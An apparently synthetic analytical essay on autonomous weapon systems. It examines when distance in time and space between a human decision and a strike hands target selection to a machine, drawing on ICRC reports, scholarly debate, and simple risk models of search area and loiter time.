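# Distance in time and space between a human decision and a killing: when has the decision passed to a machine?

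## The question and the background it needs

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The strike comes after the user's decision, somewhere within the area the weapon may search, on a target the user did not pick out. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a Geneva organisation whose mandate includes promoting the law of armed conflict. In *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (April 2018), it asked whether there is a point at which people are "so far removed in time and space" from selecting and attacking targets that "human decision-making is effectively substituted by computer-controlled processes".

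Behind it lay a two-day meeting in Geneva on 28 and 29 August 2017. Fourteen outside experts took part, among them the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Alex Leveringhaus, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch. States had until then mostly argued about whether autonomous weapons could comply with existing law. The ICRC wanted to know something else: whether, even where a user obeys the law, the "principles of humanity" and the "public conscience" permit people to hand such decisions over. (Both phrases come from the Martens Clause, the treaty provision that protects people where no specific rule applies.)

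The ICRC's list of the main ethical objections included the loss of human agency, the loss of dignity, and the growing distance between people and the battlefield. The question connects all three. On this view, distance matters because the link between decision and consequence can become so diffuse that the person's agency in the killing weakens, and the dignity of those killed suffers with it. The ICRC left the point at which the decision passes to a machine as an open question for states. In 2026 states were still discussing limits, and the ICRC was urging their expert group to adopt a draft report as the basis for treaty negotiations.

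Christof Heyns, a legal scholar, reported to the UN Human Rights Council on unlawful killings. His *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013) opens its discussion of autonomous weapons by observing that modern technology lets the societies that have it put more and more distance between those who use weapons and the lethal force they project. A drone operator, for example, sits at a computer in a faraway place. Heyns wrote that autonomous weapons would "add a new dimension to this distancing" because the robots themselves could take targeting decisions. People who were already physically absent from the killing would also become more detached from the decision to kill.

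Heyns distinguished between physically removing people from the killing and removing them from the decision to kill. A drone crew is removed only from the killing. He saw removing people from the decision as a different kind of change from gunpowder or the nuclear bomb, because it would change who uses the weapons rather than upgrade the weapons themselves. He asked states to adopt national moratoria. States discussed his report on 30 May 2013, which, according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*, was the first time they had discussed fully autonomous weapons in an international forum.

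### How an attack runs, and what autonomy changes

The U.S. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides an attack on a target that turns up during operations into six steps, which airmen call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess.

Finding means detecting something that may be a target. Fixing means establishing what and where it is, precisely enough to permit a strike. Sensors then track it continuously, and if they lose it, staff may have to go back a step or two. Most of the deliberation happens in the fourth step, which is also called "target". Staff check the proposed strike against the law of war, the rules of engagement, the no-strike list and an estimate of the harm to nearby civilians. They also match a weapon to the effect they want and obtain approval to engage. In the engage step, they confirm that the target is hostile and send the order to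 the weapon's operator. Assessing means comparing the result with what was intended, and it may lead to a second strike.

In planned attacks, the same work takes days. Detailed planning generally begins 72 hours before the 24-hour period in which crews carry out the orders. Once the joint commander has approved the missions, authority to engage passes down to the crews. A long gap between choosing a target and hitting it is routine in air warfare, but the planner and the pilot both still know the specific target, such as a particular bridge.

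Autonomy changes when a person approves a strike. In the Air Force sequence, approval is the fourth step, after people have found an object, identified it and followed it. The last human decision is the last act by which a person chose or approved the force that caused a given effect. With an autonomous weapon, that act is activation, which happens before the weapon has found what it will strike. The user may have very good reason to expect enemy radars in the area, but the weapon finds a particular radar, classes it as a target and attacks it after activation, with no further approval.

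The ICRC's current position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), defines a weapon as autonomous if it selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after activation. The weapon strikes when sensor readings (heat, shape, speed, a radar signal) match a "target profile", a generalised description of a kind of target. Its users do not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will set off a strike, or precisely when and where.

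A missile does not count as autonomous just because it navigates by itself or locks on to a target a person has already designated, and software that only advises a commander also falls outside the definition. The definition does not require artificial intelligence. It covers mines, some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they detect something that matches their target profile, and the close-in guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship. The ICRC reports that, apart from mines, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator who watches in real time and can intervene.

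Heyns defined autonomy more narrowly, calling machines "automatic" if they work in a structured, predictable setting and "autonomous" if they can function in an open one. The ICRC saw no clear technical boundary between the two and argued that a simple device can take over the decision just as a complex one can. The wider definition is better for a question about distance because it includes the landmine, which involves almost no computing but is the clearest case of a person leaving the scene before the victim arrives.

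Heyns also supplied the loop terms used throughout this debate. A drone operator is "in the loop" because the drone does not fire unless the operator acts. A supervisor who can override an autonomous weapon is "on the loop". If nobody can override it, people are "out of the loop", but Heyns noted that they remain in a "wider loop" because they set the machine's goals and decide to activate it. The parties disagree in large part about how much that wider loop matters.

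International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, has three rules that anyone using a weapon must follow. Distinction requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians.

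These rules bind people, and a person using an autonomous weapon can apply them only in advance. The ICRC therefore holds that each strike by such a weapon is a separate attack that begins when the weapon is activated, though it acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack starts. What counts as one attack, and when it starts, affects what a human decision "about an attack" can be.

### Four kinds of distance

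The phrase "removed in time and space" is imprecise. In October 2017, Leveringhaus clarified it by distinguishing four senses of distance in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons mini-series*, a set of blog posts by independent authors.

Geographical distance is the familiar kind, as when a drone operator is thousands of miles from the target. Psychological distance depends on how the killer sees the act. Leveringhaus illustrated it with the political theorist Hannah Arendt's contrast between a man who sets out to murder his old aunt and the officials who built the Nazi death camps. The officials could see themselves as people doing a job. Causal distance depends on how many steps lie between a person's act and the death, so a general who orders others to attack has some causal distance from the enemy. Temporal distance is the delay between the act and the death, as when a soldier buries a landmine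 that kills someone twenty years later.

The four kinds of distance often occur together, but Leveringhaus's own cases show that they can vary separately. In Rwanda in 1994, radical Hutus who hacked their neighbours to death at arm's length thought of them as cockroaches, so they were geographically close to their victims but psychologically remote. Drone operators who report post-traumatic stress are geographically remote but psychologically close. A general who watches his troops destroy the enemy's tanks is causally distant from the killing but need not be psychologically distant from it. The American nuclear deterrent depends on a complex chain of command that can mobilise it within a few minutes, so there is much causal distance but hardly any temporal distance.

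The word "space" in the ICRC's question is ambiguous. It could mean the distance between the user and the target, or the size of the area within which the weapon may find and strike something. When the ICRC discusses limits in space, it means the second, a weapon's scope of movement over an area. The two are independent. A drone pilot on another continent can choose one particular vehicle, whereas a soldier who lays a mine stands where it will explode but doesn't know who will step on it.

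Causal distance needs similar care. Other people stand between the general and the tanks, and each of them might refuse or notice a mistake. The user of an autonomous weapon is separated from its target by a sensor and a program. Leveringhaus reasonably counts both as causal distance, but the ICRC worries only about the second, in which no person nearer to the strike completes the decision that the first person left unfinished. He adds that none of the four is in itself a problem for humanitarian law. If an attack respects distinction, proportionality and precautions, the length of the chain behind it does not matter legally.

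### The argument in premises

Nobody at the ICRC set the reasoning out in numbered steps, but it has a definite structure:

1. Killing a person in war requires a human decision about that particular attack.
2. As the gap in time and space between the last human decision and the strike grows, the decision settles less of what happens.
3. Past some point the computer process, and no longer the person, settles whom the weapon strikes.
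4. Beyond that point the person has ceded the decision to the machine.

The first and last steps together imply that a killing beyond the threshold lacks something it needed, even if the victim was a lawful target. All four steps have critics, though not the same ones.

The first premise is moral. Heyns defended it by arguing that "a human being somewhere" has to decide to use lethal force and take responsibility for each life lost, and he cited the philosopher Peter Asaro, who finds the same requirement implicit in humanitarian law. People who judge by results reject the premise. As Heyns reports their case, robots would not kill out of panic or revenge, some experts think they could comply with the law better than soldiers do, and they should be judged against the human conduct they would replace, "which is not always a very high standard". If machines did spare more civilians, there might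 even be a duty to use them. Someone who argues this way can accept all the ICRC's concerns about distance and still deny that they count against the weapon.

Distance in time and space matters to the argument only if the premise's phrase "that particular attack" is given a reading between two extremes. If the attack begins at activation, as the ICRC's lawyers hold, the decision to activate is already a decision about every strike that follows, so an autonomous weapon meets the requirement however long it waits. If the person must instead have a specific individual or vehicle in mind, an autonomous weapon never meets the requirement, whether it strikes ten seconds or ten days later.

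The second premise is hard to deny as a tendency, since the ICRC names a longer period of operation and a wider area as major causes of uncertainty about what an activated weapon will do. The dispute is over how widely the premise applies. A cruise missile may fly a long way and land well after its launch, but its user has aimed it at a specific target. So either the premise holds only for weapons that select their targets along the way, or the selecting causes the problem and time and space only make it worse.

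One objection to the third premise, raised in the ICRC's own discussions, is that it is difficult to establish a clear point at which the functional decision shifts from human to machine. Those who make this objection would drop the search for a threshold, agree that some minimum of human control is necessary, and then work out where in the process people must be involved. The premise does not strictly require a sharp line, since there can be clear cases on either side of a blurred one, but anyone writing a rule will have to say where the unclear cases begin.

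The ICRC's statements differ on the last premise. In 2026 the ICRC rejected talk of weapons making a "decision", writing that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. But in 2018 it had written that it is not enough to point out that humans developed, deployed and activated the system, because the intent of the person who activates it must also connect closely enough with the specific attack that results. The United States Department of Defense's 2015 law of war manual, which the ICRC quotes, comes surprisingly close to the 2018 statement. It describes mines as exploding because of the presence or contact of a person or vehicle, "rather than by the decision of the operator".

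Part of this disagreement is about what "ceding a decision" means. It need not mean that the machine deliberates, and Heyns warned that autonomy in a robot is nothing like free will or moral agency. If it means only that a machine process, and not a person, determines whether the weapon attacks a particular person or object, the fourth premise adds almost nothing to the third. Anyone who maintains that a human always decides must then either deny that sensors and software ever determine whom the weapon strikes, or hold that the decision to activate the weapon is the only human decision a killing requires.

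## From choosing a target to describing a kind of target

A commander attacking enemy armour might order a drone crew to hit a particular armoured vehicle at a particular street corner immediately. Or she might launch an autonomous weapon to strike any vehicle that matches a stored signature within ten square kilometres during the next two hours. The ICRC used this contrast in 2018 to explain what an autonomous weapon changes, though it wrote "x" instead of giving figures for the area and duration. Both orders are human decisions, and a conscientious commander could give either.

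Her order to the drone crew settles which vehicle they hit, where and when, while her order to the autonomous weapon only sets limits on these things. If the weapon works properly, any strike will hit something that matches the signature, inside the area and within two hours. But someone may be walking past the vehicle, it may stand beside a clinic, or its crew may be climbing out with their hands up. Because she does not know which vehicle the weapon will strike, or when, she can only estimate how likely these things are when she launches it.

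### Sensor, analysis and force

Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, published a discussion paper, *Target profiles* (2019), that sorts weapons by what a person has to specify. A gunner specifies a "where and when". He judges, perhaps wrongly, that the target is at a certain spot and aims the shell there. The shell needs no description of the target because the gunner has already chosen a location. With other weapons, a person specifies a "what" by describing the target, and the weapon's sensor readings determine where and when it strikes.

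Weapons of this kind all follow the same sequence. A sensor produces data about the surroundings. The weapon compares the data with its target profile and, if they match, applies force at that time and place. This happens inside what Article 36 calls an "envelope" of time and space, without human engagement. A weapon may sense and analyse hundreds of objects before it strikes one, and nobody looks at any of the readings, including those that lead to the strike.

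The analysis can be as simple as a landmine's spring giving way under a weight of ten kilograms. Some anti-armour munitions search for a heat source of a certain shape, some torpedoes for the sound of a ship, and some anti-missile weapons for a radar signature.

The user's intention has to be translated twice before a sensor can use it. Suppose she wants to destroy the tanks that threaten her troops. She describes them as a kind of target, enemy armoured vehicles, and engineers have already translated that kind into a pattern of sensor data, called a profile. Article 36 concludes that a profile is "always only an approximation of intent".

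Its example is a weapon that targets the heat of any vehicle engine. Where civilians also drive, their cars match the profile as well as tanks do. Suppose the area contains four tanks and sixteen cars, and the weapon strikes only the first vehicle it comes across, which is equally likely to be any of the twenty. The chance that it destroys a tank is 4 in 20, or 20%. If twelve of the cars drive away, the chance rises to 4 in 8, or 50%, although the commander's intention, the weapon and its program have not changed.

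A more accurate profile would bring the pattern the sensor detects closer to the kind of thing the user meant. But even with a perfect profile, which matched every enemy tank and never a car, the user would not have chosen which of the four tanks the weapon destroys, and so which crew it kills.

### The cruise missile

Suppose officers fire a cruise missile at a bridge two hours' flight away, while an autonomous weapon strikes a few kilometres from its user after ten minutes. The cruise missile travels much farther and takes much longer to strike. But as Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, points out in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), a missile that flies to coordinates fixed in advance cannot select targets.

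The delay can still do harm. A bus may drive onto the bridge while the missile is in the air, and its passengers will die although neither a person nor a machine chose them. The officers' decision was complete when they made it but had since gone out of date. It would have been incomplete from the start if they had told the missile to find a bridge.

Conversely, a machine can select targets even when very little time or space separates the human decision from the firing. The Phalanx gun, which defends warships against missiles, searches, assesses threats, tracks and fires without input from its operator during the engagement. The operator may be on the same ship, and the engagement may take seconds. So distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for a machine process to replace a person's choice of target.

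For a decision to pass to a machine, there must be not only distance but also a choice that the person leaves open and the machine settles. When the person makes the last human decision, more than one thing could, as far as she knows, set off the strike. The weapon's sensor readings then determine which of them does, and no person checks the match before the weapon fires. Time and area matter because they affect how much the person leaves open. A weapon that searches one field for five minutes may come across a single candidate, while one that searches a province for a week may come across thousands.

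You cannot always tell from a weapon's capabilities whether a person or the machine chooses the target. Some missiles lock on to a target only after launch. The operator generally fires one when she expects it to find the particular target she has in mind, but if she widens the same missile's settings so that it may lock on to any member of a class within a search area, she leaves the choice to the machine. Sari gives the similar example of the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that can recognise targets. The pilot normally assigns a target to each bomb, but the manufacturer, Rafael, lets the user decide as a matter of policy whether the bomb may strike something else if it cannot find that target.

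### What counts as selecting

Most definitions of an autonomous weapon depend on the word "select", but there is no agreed account of what selecting a target involves. Sari looked for one in NATO's targeting doctrine and found a narrowing process that covers more than the Air Force's kill chain. It starts when the alliance's political council approves the sets of targets that staff may work on, and it ends when the crew about to fire confirm that the object in front of them is the target on the approved list.

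A weapon could in theory take over all of this, but Sari considers that unrealistic at present. The important cases lie between that and a cruise missile, which takes over none of it. In these cases, people choose a category of target and the machine finds individual targets within it. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, flies to an area, searches for radar emissions, compares each one with a library of hostile air-defence radars and dives on a match. People have already decided that such radars are military targets, compiled the library and set how close a match must be, so the machine determines only whether a particular emitter is one of them.

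Sari then imagines a weapon modelled on the SPICE-250 that searches for both mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns. If it finds several, it ranks them, allocates its attack among them and tracks the chosen target until it strikes. This weapon makes more of the decision than the Harpy does, because it also selects which target to attack first. Its identification of targets is also less certain, because it relies on learned visual features that only correlate with being a military vehicle, whereas the Harpy recognises a radar by the hostile emission that makes it a target.

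How much of this process "select" covers matters in practice. In June 2026 the draft text before the UN expert group described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by the person operating it. If "select" means only the final approval, a person who rubber-stamps every target a machine proposes has done the selecting, and the weapon falls outside the definition. Sari would avoid this by reading "select" broadly, to include identifying targets and all the choices that narrow the pool, and then asking which of these tasks people did before activation and which they left to the machine.

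In 2018, Britain used a stricter reading of "select". Its delegation said that Phalanx could detect targets using parameters set by its controller, but could not both detect and select them by its own reasoning. If selection requires that sort of reasoning, hardly any weapon in service selects anything, and the decision about whom to strike almost never passes to a machine. This reading is too strict for the ICRC's question, because Phalanx determines which incoming missile it fires at, whether or not one calls the process reasoning.

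The draft text also excludes a weapon when the personnel involved determine "the specific target or group of targets". Sari supports this exclusion because it puts the boundary at the choice of a particular thing. But "group" is vague. Five tanks that a commander has located on a road are a specific group. If "the enemy tanks in that valley" also counts when she has located none of them, the exclusion will cover many weapons that find their own targets. To keep the boundary where Sari wants it, the exclusion would have to require that personnel have located the members of the group, not merely described them.

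His reading affects the attacker's legal duty to verify targets. He divides that duty into gathering information, judging how reliable it is, classifying the target in law, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one the classification refers to. Someone can know that rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the object a sensor has just detected is a rocket launcher or a lorry. A user who activates an autonomous weapon has no particular object to confirm, so the duty of confirming it falls to the machine.

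The ICRC maintains that only people can make the legal assessments. Sari objects that no autonomous weapon could then be lawful, which the ICRC does not claim. A defender of the ICRC could answer that users have in effect verified every target before activation if they have good reason to think that all emitters of a certain type in the area are hostile. This is plausible for a Harpy sent against radars whose signals nothing else produces, but less plausible when the target profile is a less reliable guide to what an object is.

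Sari agrees with critics of autonomous weapons that a machine completes the selection, but he denies that the law forbids this. In his view, people may delegate even the whole of verification, provided the machine can meet the legal standard and the military benefit outweighs any likely humanitarian harm.

### Whether a program only carries out earlier decisions

In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), the philosopher Michael Robillard rejects the idea that a machine takes over any part of the decision. He criticises two arguments against autonomous weapons. Sparrow had argued that they leave nobody responsible for a death. Purves and colleagues had argued that nobody can reduce moral reasoning to a code, and that a machine cannot act for the right reasons. Robillard thinks both arguments assume, incoherently, that a weapon can make genuine decisions without being responsible for them.

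If an autonomous weapon really decides, it is an agent that can be held responsible. Otherwise, its program only carries out decisions that people made when they designed, programmed and deployed it. Robillard takes the second view, which he summed up as "no killer robots, just us" in a blog post, *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017). This view is plausible in everyday cases. Someone who tells her bank to pay every bill under £100 has decided to pay those bills, and nobody would say that she has handed over her spending decisions to a computer.

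But suppose the bank pays a fraudulent bill for £90. Her instruction covered that bill, yet she never judged it. The ICRC's 2018 report contains the equivalent reply about weapons, which is that a user who makes a general targeting decision is not applying her intent to each specific attack. On this argument, it may be acceptable to let a machine carry out a task, but not to delegate the decision to kill.

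Someone who makes a general rule in advance does not have the facts of the case, as someone judging the case itself would, and nobody can make an exception once the rule is running. A weapon programmed to strike when it finds a match will do so every time. The ICRC notes that a person who comes across an enemy combatant fitting the description may still decide not to attack, perhaps for ethical reasons that go beyond whether the combatant is a lawful target.

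Robillard is right that the machine does not decide in the sense that people do, but people may still have ceded something. If two passengers toss a coin for the last seat on a plane, the coin has no intentions and only the passengers make decisions, but the toss settles who gets the seat because they agreed to let it. Similarly, people can be the only ones who decide anything about an autonomous weapon and still leave undecided which vehicle it will strike.

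Whether they have done so depends on the case. If a commander knows that there is only one radar in the search area and that nothing else there transmits on its frequencies, her general instruction specifies that radar as surely as pointing at it would. Robillard's view fits that case well, but it does not fit the area with four tanks and sixteen cars. There, the engineers chose a sensor and wrote the profile, and the commander chose the place and the hours, but even together their decisions do not specify which vehicle the weapon hits.

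Machine learning weakens his view further. Article 36 warns that when engineers train a program on examples instead of writing out the features of a target, people may be unable to tell which features trigger a match. The weapon then kills partly by criteria that no person chose, although people did choose to rely on the program. If the weapon can also change its target profile after activation, the user may not even know under what conditions it will strike.

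The reply to Robillard shows that nobody judged the particular case, but not that anybody had to. A commander who relies on subordinates may never judge the particular case either, though a subordinate can. Robillard could accept that people leave something for the machine to settle and still ask why that matters, as long as they are accountable for the result.

Sparrow himself concedes in *Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) that the strongest argument that these weapons fail to respect the enemy's humanity works only if the robot itself does the killing. If people merely use the robot to kill, he thinks the objection has to rest on an account of respect that is "essentially conventional", though still strong enough to justify a ban. Robillard's argument therefore seriously weakens the view of the robot as an executioner. An objection that withstands his argument has to explain what is wrong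 with killing someone when no person has judged that case.

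## How time and area make the result of an attack uncertain

When a commander activates an autonomous weapon, she relies on what she knows about the search area at that moment. She may have watched it through a drone's camera or read a patrol's report. The weapon strikes later, and by then some of what she knew may be wrong. According to the ICRC, her information is likely to be less accurate if the weapon searches a wider area or operates for longer. Conditions differ from place to place, so a wider area contains more that she has not checked, and a longer operation gives conditions more time to change.

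The ICRC contrasts a weapon that flies for ten minutes with one that loiters for two days. A commander who has just seen only enemy vehicles on a road has good reason to think the road will be much the same in ten minutes. Over two days, the enemy may withdraw, refugees may use the road, and farmers may drive to market and back. Landmines are the extreme case, because a mine stays active indefinitely unless it has a mechanism that destroys or disables it.

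A user faces this uncertainty even if she understands her weapon perfectly. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) distinguishes between knowing how a system works and knowing what outcome it will produce. A soldier who lays a landmine, for example, may know exactly how it works but not who will step on it.

### What goes out of date

A vehicle can drive off within minutes of a scout reporting its coordinates, which makes them useless. This is one reason armed forces want weapons that can search. Robert Work, US Deputy Secretary of Defense from 2014 to 2017, describes an American example in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, to hunt for ballistic missile launchers whose crews fired, drove off and hid.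 Such a weapon makes up for the user's old information by looking for the target again.

The people near the target also change, and a sensor helps less with this. A weapon that homes in on engine heat may follow a tank to its new position without detecting the family now sheltering beside it.

A target's legal status can change even if the target doesn't move. The law protects soldiers who surrender or whose wounds have put them out of the fight, so a soldier who was a lawful target when the commander activated the weapon may no longer be one when it finds him. The ICRC says a description of lawful human targets would have to cover fighters and civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, but exclude anyone who is surrendering or out of the fight. Whether a person fits that description can change from moment to moment, so the ICRC considers it "highly doubtful" that anyone could program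 a weapon to identify enemy combatants.

Objects change status too. A lorry that carried ammunition yesterday may carry flour today, with the same engine and the same outline. When the weapon strikes, it has a current reading of the lorry's heat and shape, but the judgement that the lorry was a military objective dates from activation or earlier. The search updates old information about location, but it can update old information about status only if the change shows up in something the sensor measures.

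### Control as a path from decision to consequence

In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), S. Kate Devitt draws on the theory of knowledge to suggest thinking of human control over a weapon as a path from a decision to its consequences. Her example is an expert archer, who senses the wind changing and shoots during a lull. A novice may want to hit the bullseye just as much, but he lacks full control because he shoots rashly and without the skill to guide the arrow there.

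Once an arrow has left the bow, even an expert archer depends on the wind. Devitt concludes that control over a projectile depends on how much time passes between the decision and its consequences, and on what could affect the outcome in between. Because of the second condition, a delay does not reduce control by itself. An arrow that flies for three seconds in a gale may be less under the archer's control than one that flies for ten seconds in still air.

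Devitt then imagines an arrow with stabilisers that return it to the course the archer set. Nobody controls this arrow in flight, she writes, but it still follows human intent. She puts Tomahawk cruise missiles and loitering munitions in the same category, because they keep heading towards a target that a person selected. This is true of a loitering munition whose operator has picked out a particular vehicle, but not of the Harpy, which has no selected target until it detects a radar.

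Devitt also uses the philosopher Robert Nozick's test of knowledge, under which a person knows something only if she would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. Devitt applies the test to a soldier in a tank whose data feed shows civilians in front of a building the soldier is about to shell. The enemy has faked the feed to stop her from firing, but civilians happen to be walking past. Her belief is true, and she has good reason for it because the feed has always been reliable. But she would have believed the same if the street had been empty, so she does not know that the civilians are there.

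Devitt does not apply the test to the delay after activation, but it fits that case well. Suppose a commander checks at noon that a field is free of civilians, activates a weapon, and receives no further reports. At three o'clock the field is still empty, so her belief that it is empty is true. But she would believe the same if a family had arrived at two, because she would have received no report of it. Her belief stopped tracking the facts when she stopped receiving information. Soldiers don't have to meet so strict a standard, and a gunner also fails it while his shell is in the air. But that lasts perhaps a minute, while the commander fails it for as long as her weapon searches.

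Autonomy could also shorten the period in which neither a person nor a machine responds to new information. Devitt imagines a child who walks into a building after someone has fired at it. For most of the history of long-range weapons, she writes, people have accepted such deaths as terrible but not immoral, because those who fired did the best they could with what they knew. She asks whether it would be right for the projectile itself to abort or change course when it receives new information, and writes that preventing the harm "seems just".

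This would be an advantage over a bomb that falls on fixed coordinates whatever happens after its release. But it supports only letting a machine call off an attack on a target that a person chose. Letting a machine choose the target needs a further argument, because software that wrongly aborts an attack loses the user a missile and perhaps an opportunity, while software that wrongly matches a school bus to a target profile kills the passengers. Devitt does not set out to justify or condemn autonomous weapons, and she expressly leaves aside the objection that operators are too distant, psychologically and spatially, to act morally.

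### A target that keeps moving

A sighting of a moving target loses value quickly, because the area where the target could be grows with the square of the time since the sighting. If someone last saw the target a time *t* ago, and it can travel at speeds up to *v*, it may now be anywhere within a distance *vt* of where it was seen, which is a circle of area π(*vt*)².

Ten minutes after a sighting, a warship that can make 30 knots (30 nautical miles per hour) may be up to 5 nautical miles from where it was seen, anywhere in a circle of about 79 square nautical miles. After thirty minutes it may be up to 15 nautical miles away, in a circle of about 707 square nautical miles. Tripling the delay multiplies the area by nine, because the area depends on the square of the radius. A ship that holds its course stays close to a predictable line, but if it may turn at any moment, a searcher must be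 ready to search the whole circle.

The US Navy faced this problem with the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM), which became operational in 1982. A crew fired the missile in the direction of an enemy ship with only an estimate of the ship's range. If the missile had not detected a target by the end of its flight, it began a radar search. Work writes that the search pattern covered the area into which the ship could have moved at top speed since launch, which is the circle just described. According to *Tomahawk Part 2* (2020), a post on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, the search cut the missile's reach from 450 nautical miles to about 250. At three-quarters of the speed of sound, the missile would take about half an hour to fly that far.

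The sighting was already old when the crew fired, so the time since launch understates how out of date it was. Naval Gazing, which relies largely on a book by the naval historian Norman Friedman, describes how the Navy located distant ships by combining reports from satellites, patrol aircraft and direction-finders, many of which did not report continuously. In the early 1970s a report typically took several hours to reach the ship that would fire. The Navy later reduced this delay, usually to less than an hour.

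At the worst of that range, an hour, plus half an hour of flight, the target may be 45 nautical miles from where it was last seen, in a circle of about 6,400 square nautical miles. That is nine times the area that the flight alone would give. Staff narrowed the area by projecting each ship's estimated course and speed. Still, the age of the information at the time of the strike matters more than the time between the last human decision and the strike, and the two can differ widely.

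A larger circle also contains more ships that are not the target. Suppose, for illustration, that every 1,000 square nautical miles contains one neutral ship the missile could mistake for its target. The circle then contains on average 0.08 such ships ten minutes after the sighting, 0.7 after thirty minutes and 6.4 after ninety. The Navy tried to reduce the danger by planning flight paths to keep merchant ships out of the missile's view. Another safeguard was a receiver set to detect the target's type of radar, but it worked only if the target had its radar on.

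These measures were only partly successful. Naval Gazing reports a simulation from the 1980s in which crews fired 139 missiles. Seventeen hit the intended ship, 53 hit other enemy ships and eight hit neutral ships. The Navy's goal was for 90% to hit the original target. More than three-quarters of the missiles that hit a ship hit one that the crew had not aimed at. These figures come second-hand from a single simulation and are not evidence of how the missile would perform in combat, where the Navy never used it. But they do show how much the success rate depends on which hits are counted. Half of the missiles struck an enemy ship, which Naval Gazing considers a good result, but only about one in eight struck the ship that the crew had chosen.

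The missile was in service only briefly. In a 2016 history of the Tomahawk, the U.S. Naval Institute attributes this to the fleet's inability at the time to identify and target ships several hundred miles away, and to the distance a fast ship could cover while a subsonic missile was on its way. Naval Gazing adds that the Navy quickly gave up the missile when the Cold War ended and converted its stock to attack targets on land. The two explanations are compatible, since a missile that often found the wrong ship would have been easier to give up once the Soviet fleet no longer seemed a threat. Both concern how useful the missile was, so its withdrawal is evidence that moving targets are hard to find, but not that the Navy objected to letting a missile choose one.

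Later tests addressed the problem of outdated information by updating the missile in flight. According to C4ISRNET's *Networking enables Tomahawk to hit moving target* (2015), the destroyer USS Kidd fired a newer Tomahawk that followed a planned route until a surveillance aircraft reported the target ship's position. A control centre in California sent the update to the missile, which hit the moving ship. A missile on a long flight can therefore use information gathered after launch, provided that someone keeps watching the target and communications hold. A user would need the same conditions to recall the weapon.

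### Wrong objects that turn up

Harmless objects can also enter the search area while the weapon is active. Suppose that civilian lorries with the same heat signature as army lorries enter at an average rate of λ per square kilometre per hour. If the area is *A* square kilometres and the weapon is active for *T* hours, an average of λ*AT* such lorries will enter. If they arrive independently, the chance that at least one enters is 1 − exp(−λ*AT*), where exp is the exponential function.

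At an invented rate of λ = 0.001, one wrong lorry turns up on average every hundred hours in a search area of 10 square kilometres. The table shows the chance that at least one arrives while the weapon is active.

| Search area | 10 minutes | 6 hours | 48 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km² | 0.02% | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| 10 km² | 0.2% | 5.8% | 38% |
| 100 km² | 1.7% | 45% | 99% |

With a search area of 10 square kilometres, the risk is about 1 in 600 for the ICRC's ten-minute flight and more than 1 in 3 for its two-day loiter. The weapon, profile and place are the same in both cases.

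The formula uses only the product of time and area, so a user can trade one for the other. Searching 100 square kilometres for just under five hours carries the same risk as searching 10 square kilometres for two days. A rule that limited only the duration would therefore let a user run the same risk by searching a larger area. While the risk is small, doubling either the time or the area roughly doubles it. Once the risk is close to certainty, further time adds little to the chance of meeting at least one wrong lorry, but it keeps adding to the number the weapon may meet.

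These figures assume that the user checked that there were no civilian lorries in the area at the start, that the weapon observes the whole area continuously, and that it stays active for the full period. If civilian lorries were already present, the risk would be higher than the table shows, even for the shortest flight. Without either of the other two assumptions, the risk would be lower. A real loitering munition sees only a strip of ground at a time and may miss a lorry that passes through, and one that finds an enemy lorry in the first hour destroys itself along with its target and poses no danger afterwards.

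Civilians also move together, as when they flee, travel in convoys or go to market on the same morning. If the same average number of civilian lorries come in groups of ten, the chance of meeting any in 10 square kilometres over 48 hours falls from 38% to about 5%. But each group that arrives exposes ten lorries to the weapon, so the average number exposed is unchanged. A user who looked only at the chance of meeting one would wrongly think the attack was safer.

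A more serious difficulty is that users rarely know λ, and fighting can change it. If a nearby town falls and the true rate becomes ten times the estimate, the risk for a ten-minute search of 10 square kilometres rises from about 0.2% to 1.7%, and the risk for a two-day search of the same area rises from 38% to 99%. A user can therefore misjudge civilian traffic badly and still be right that a short search of a small area carries a low risk, but for a long search she has to forecast how people will behave in future fighting.

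American officials also worried about time and area when they considered LOCAAS. It could fly up to 70 miles, search a box of 62 square miles (about 160 square kilometres) and destroy anything that matched its library of targets. Against nearer targets, it would have had fuel left to search a larger area. Work reports that it passed its tests, but the Pentagon never fielded it because its leaders thought the risk of unintended strikes was too high, especially as the area grew or the mission lengthened. They had no error rate measured in combat when they judged this risk, but they were judging a weapon that existed and worked. A data link would have let the weapon ask an operator for instructions, but it would have cost more and given the enemy something to attack.

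### Cluttered and empty places

The rate λ depends on how often civilian objects enter the area and how many of them match the weapon's target profile. A better profile lowers λ, and so does keeping people away. The ICRC notes that armed forces sometimes put up barriers to keep civilians out of the area where an autonomous weapon is active, and that many of these weapons stay fixed in one place. But it also reports that militaries are investing in offensive loitering munitions and extending autonomous weapons to more kinds of targets and situations. They would then be using such weapons where λ is higher and harder to estimate.

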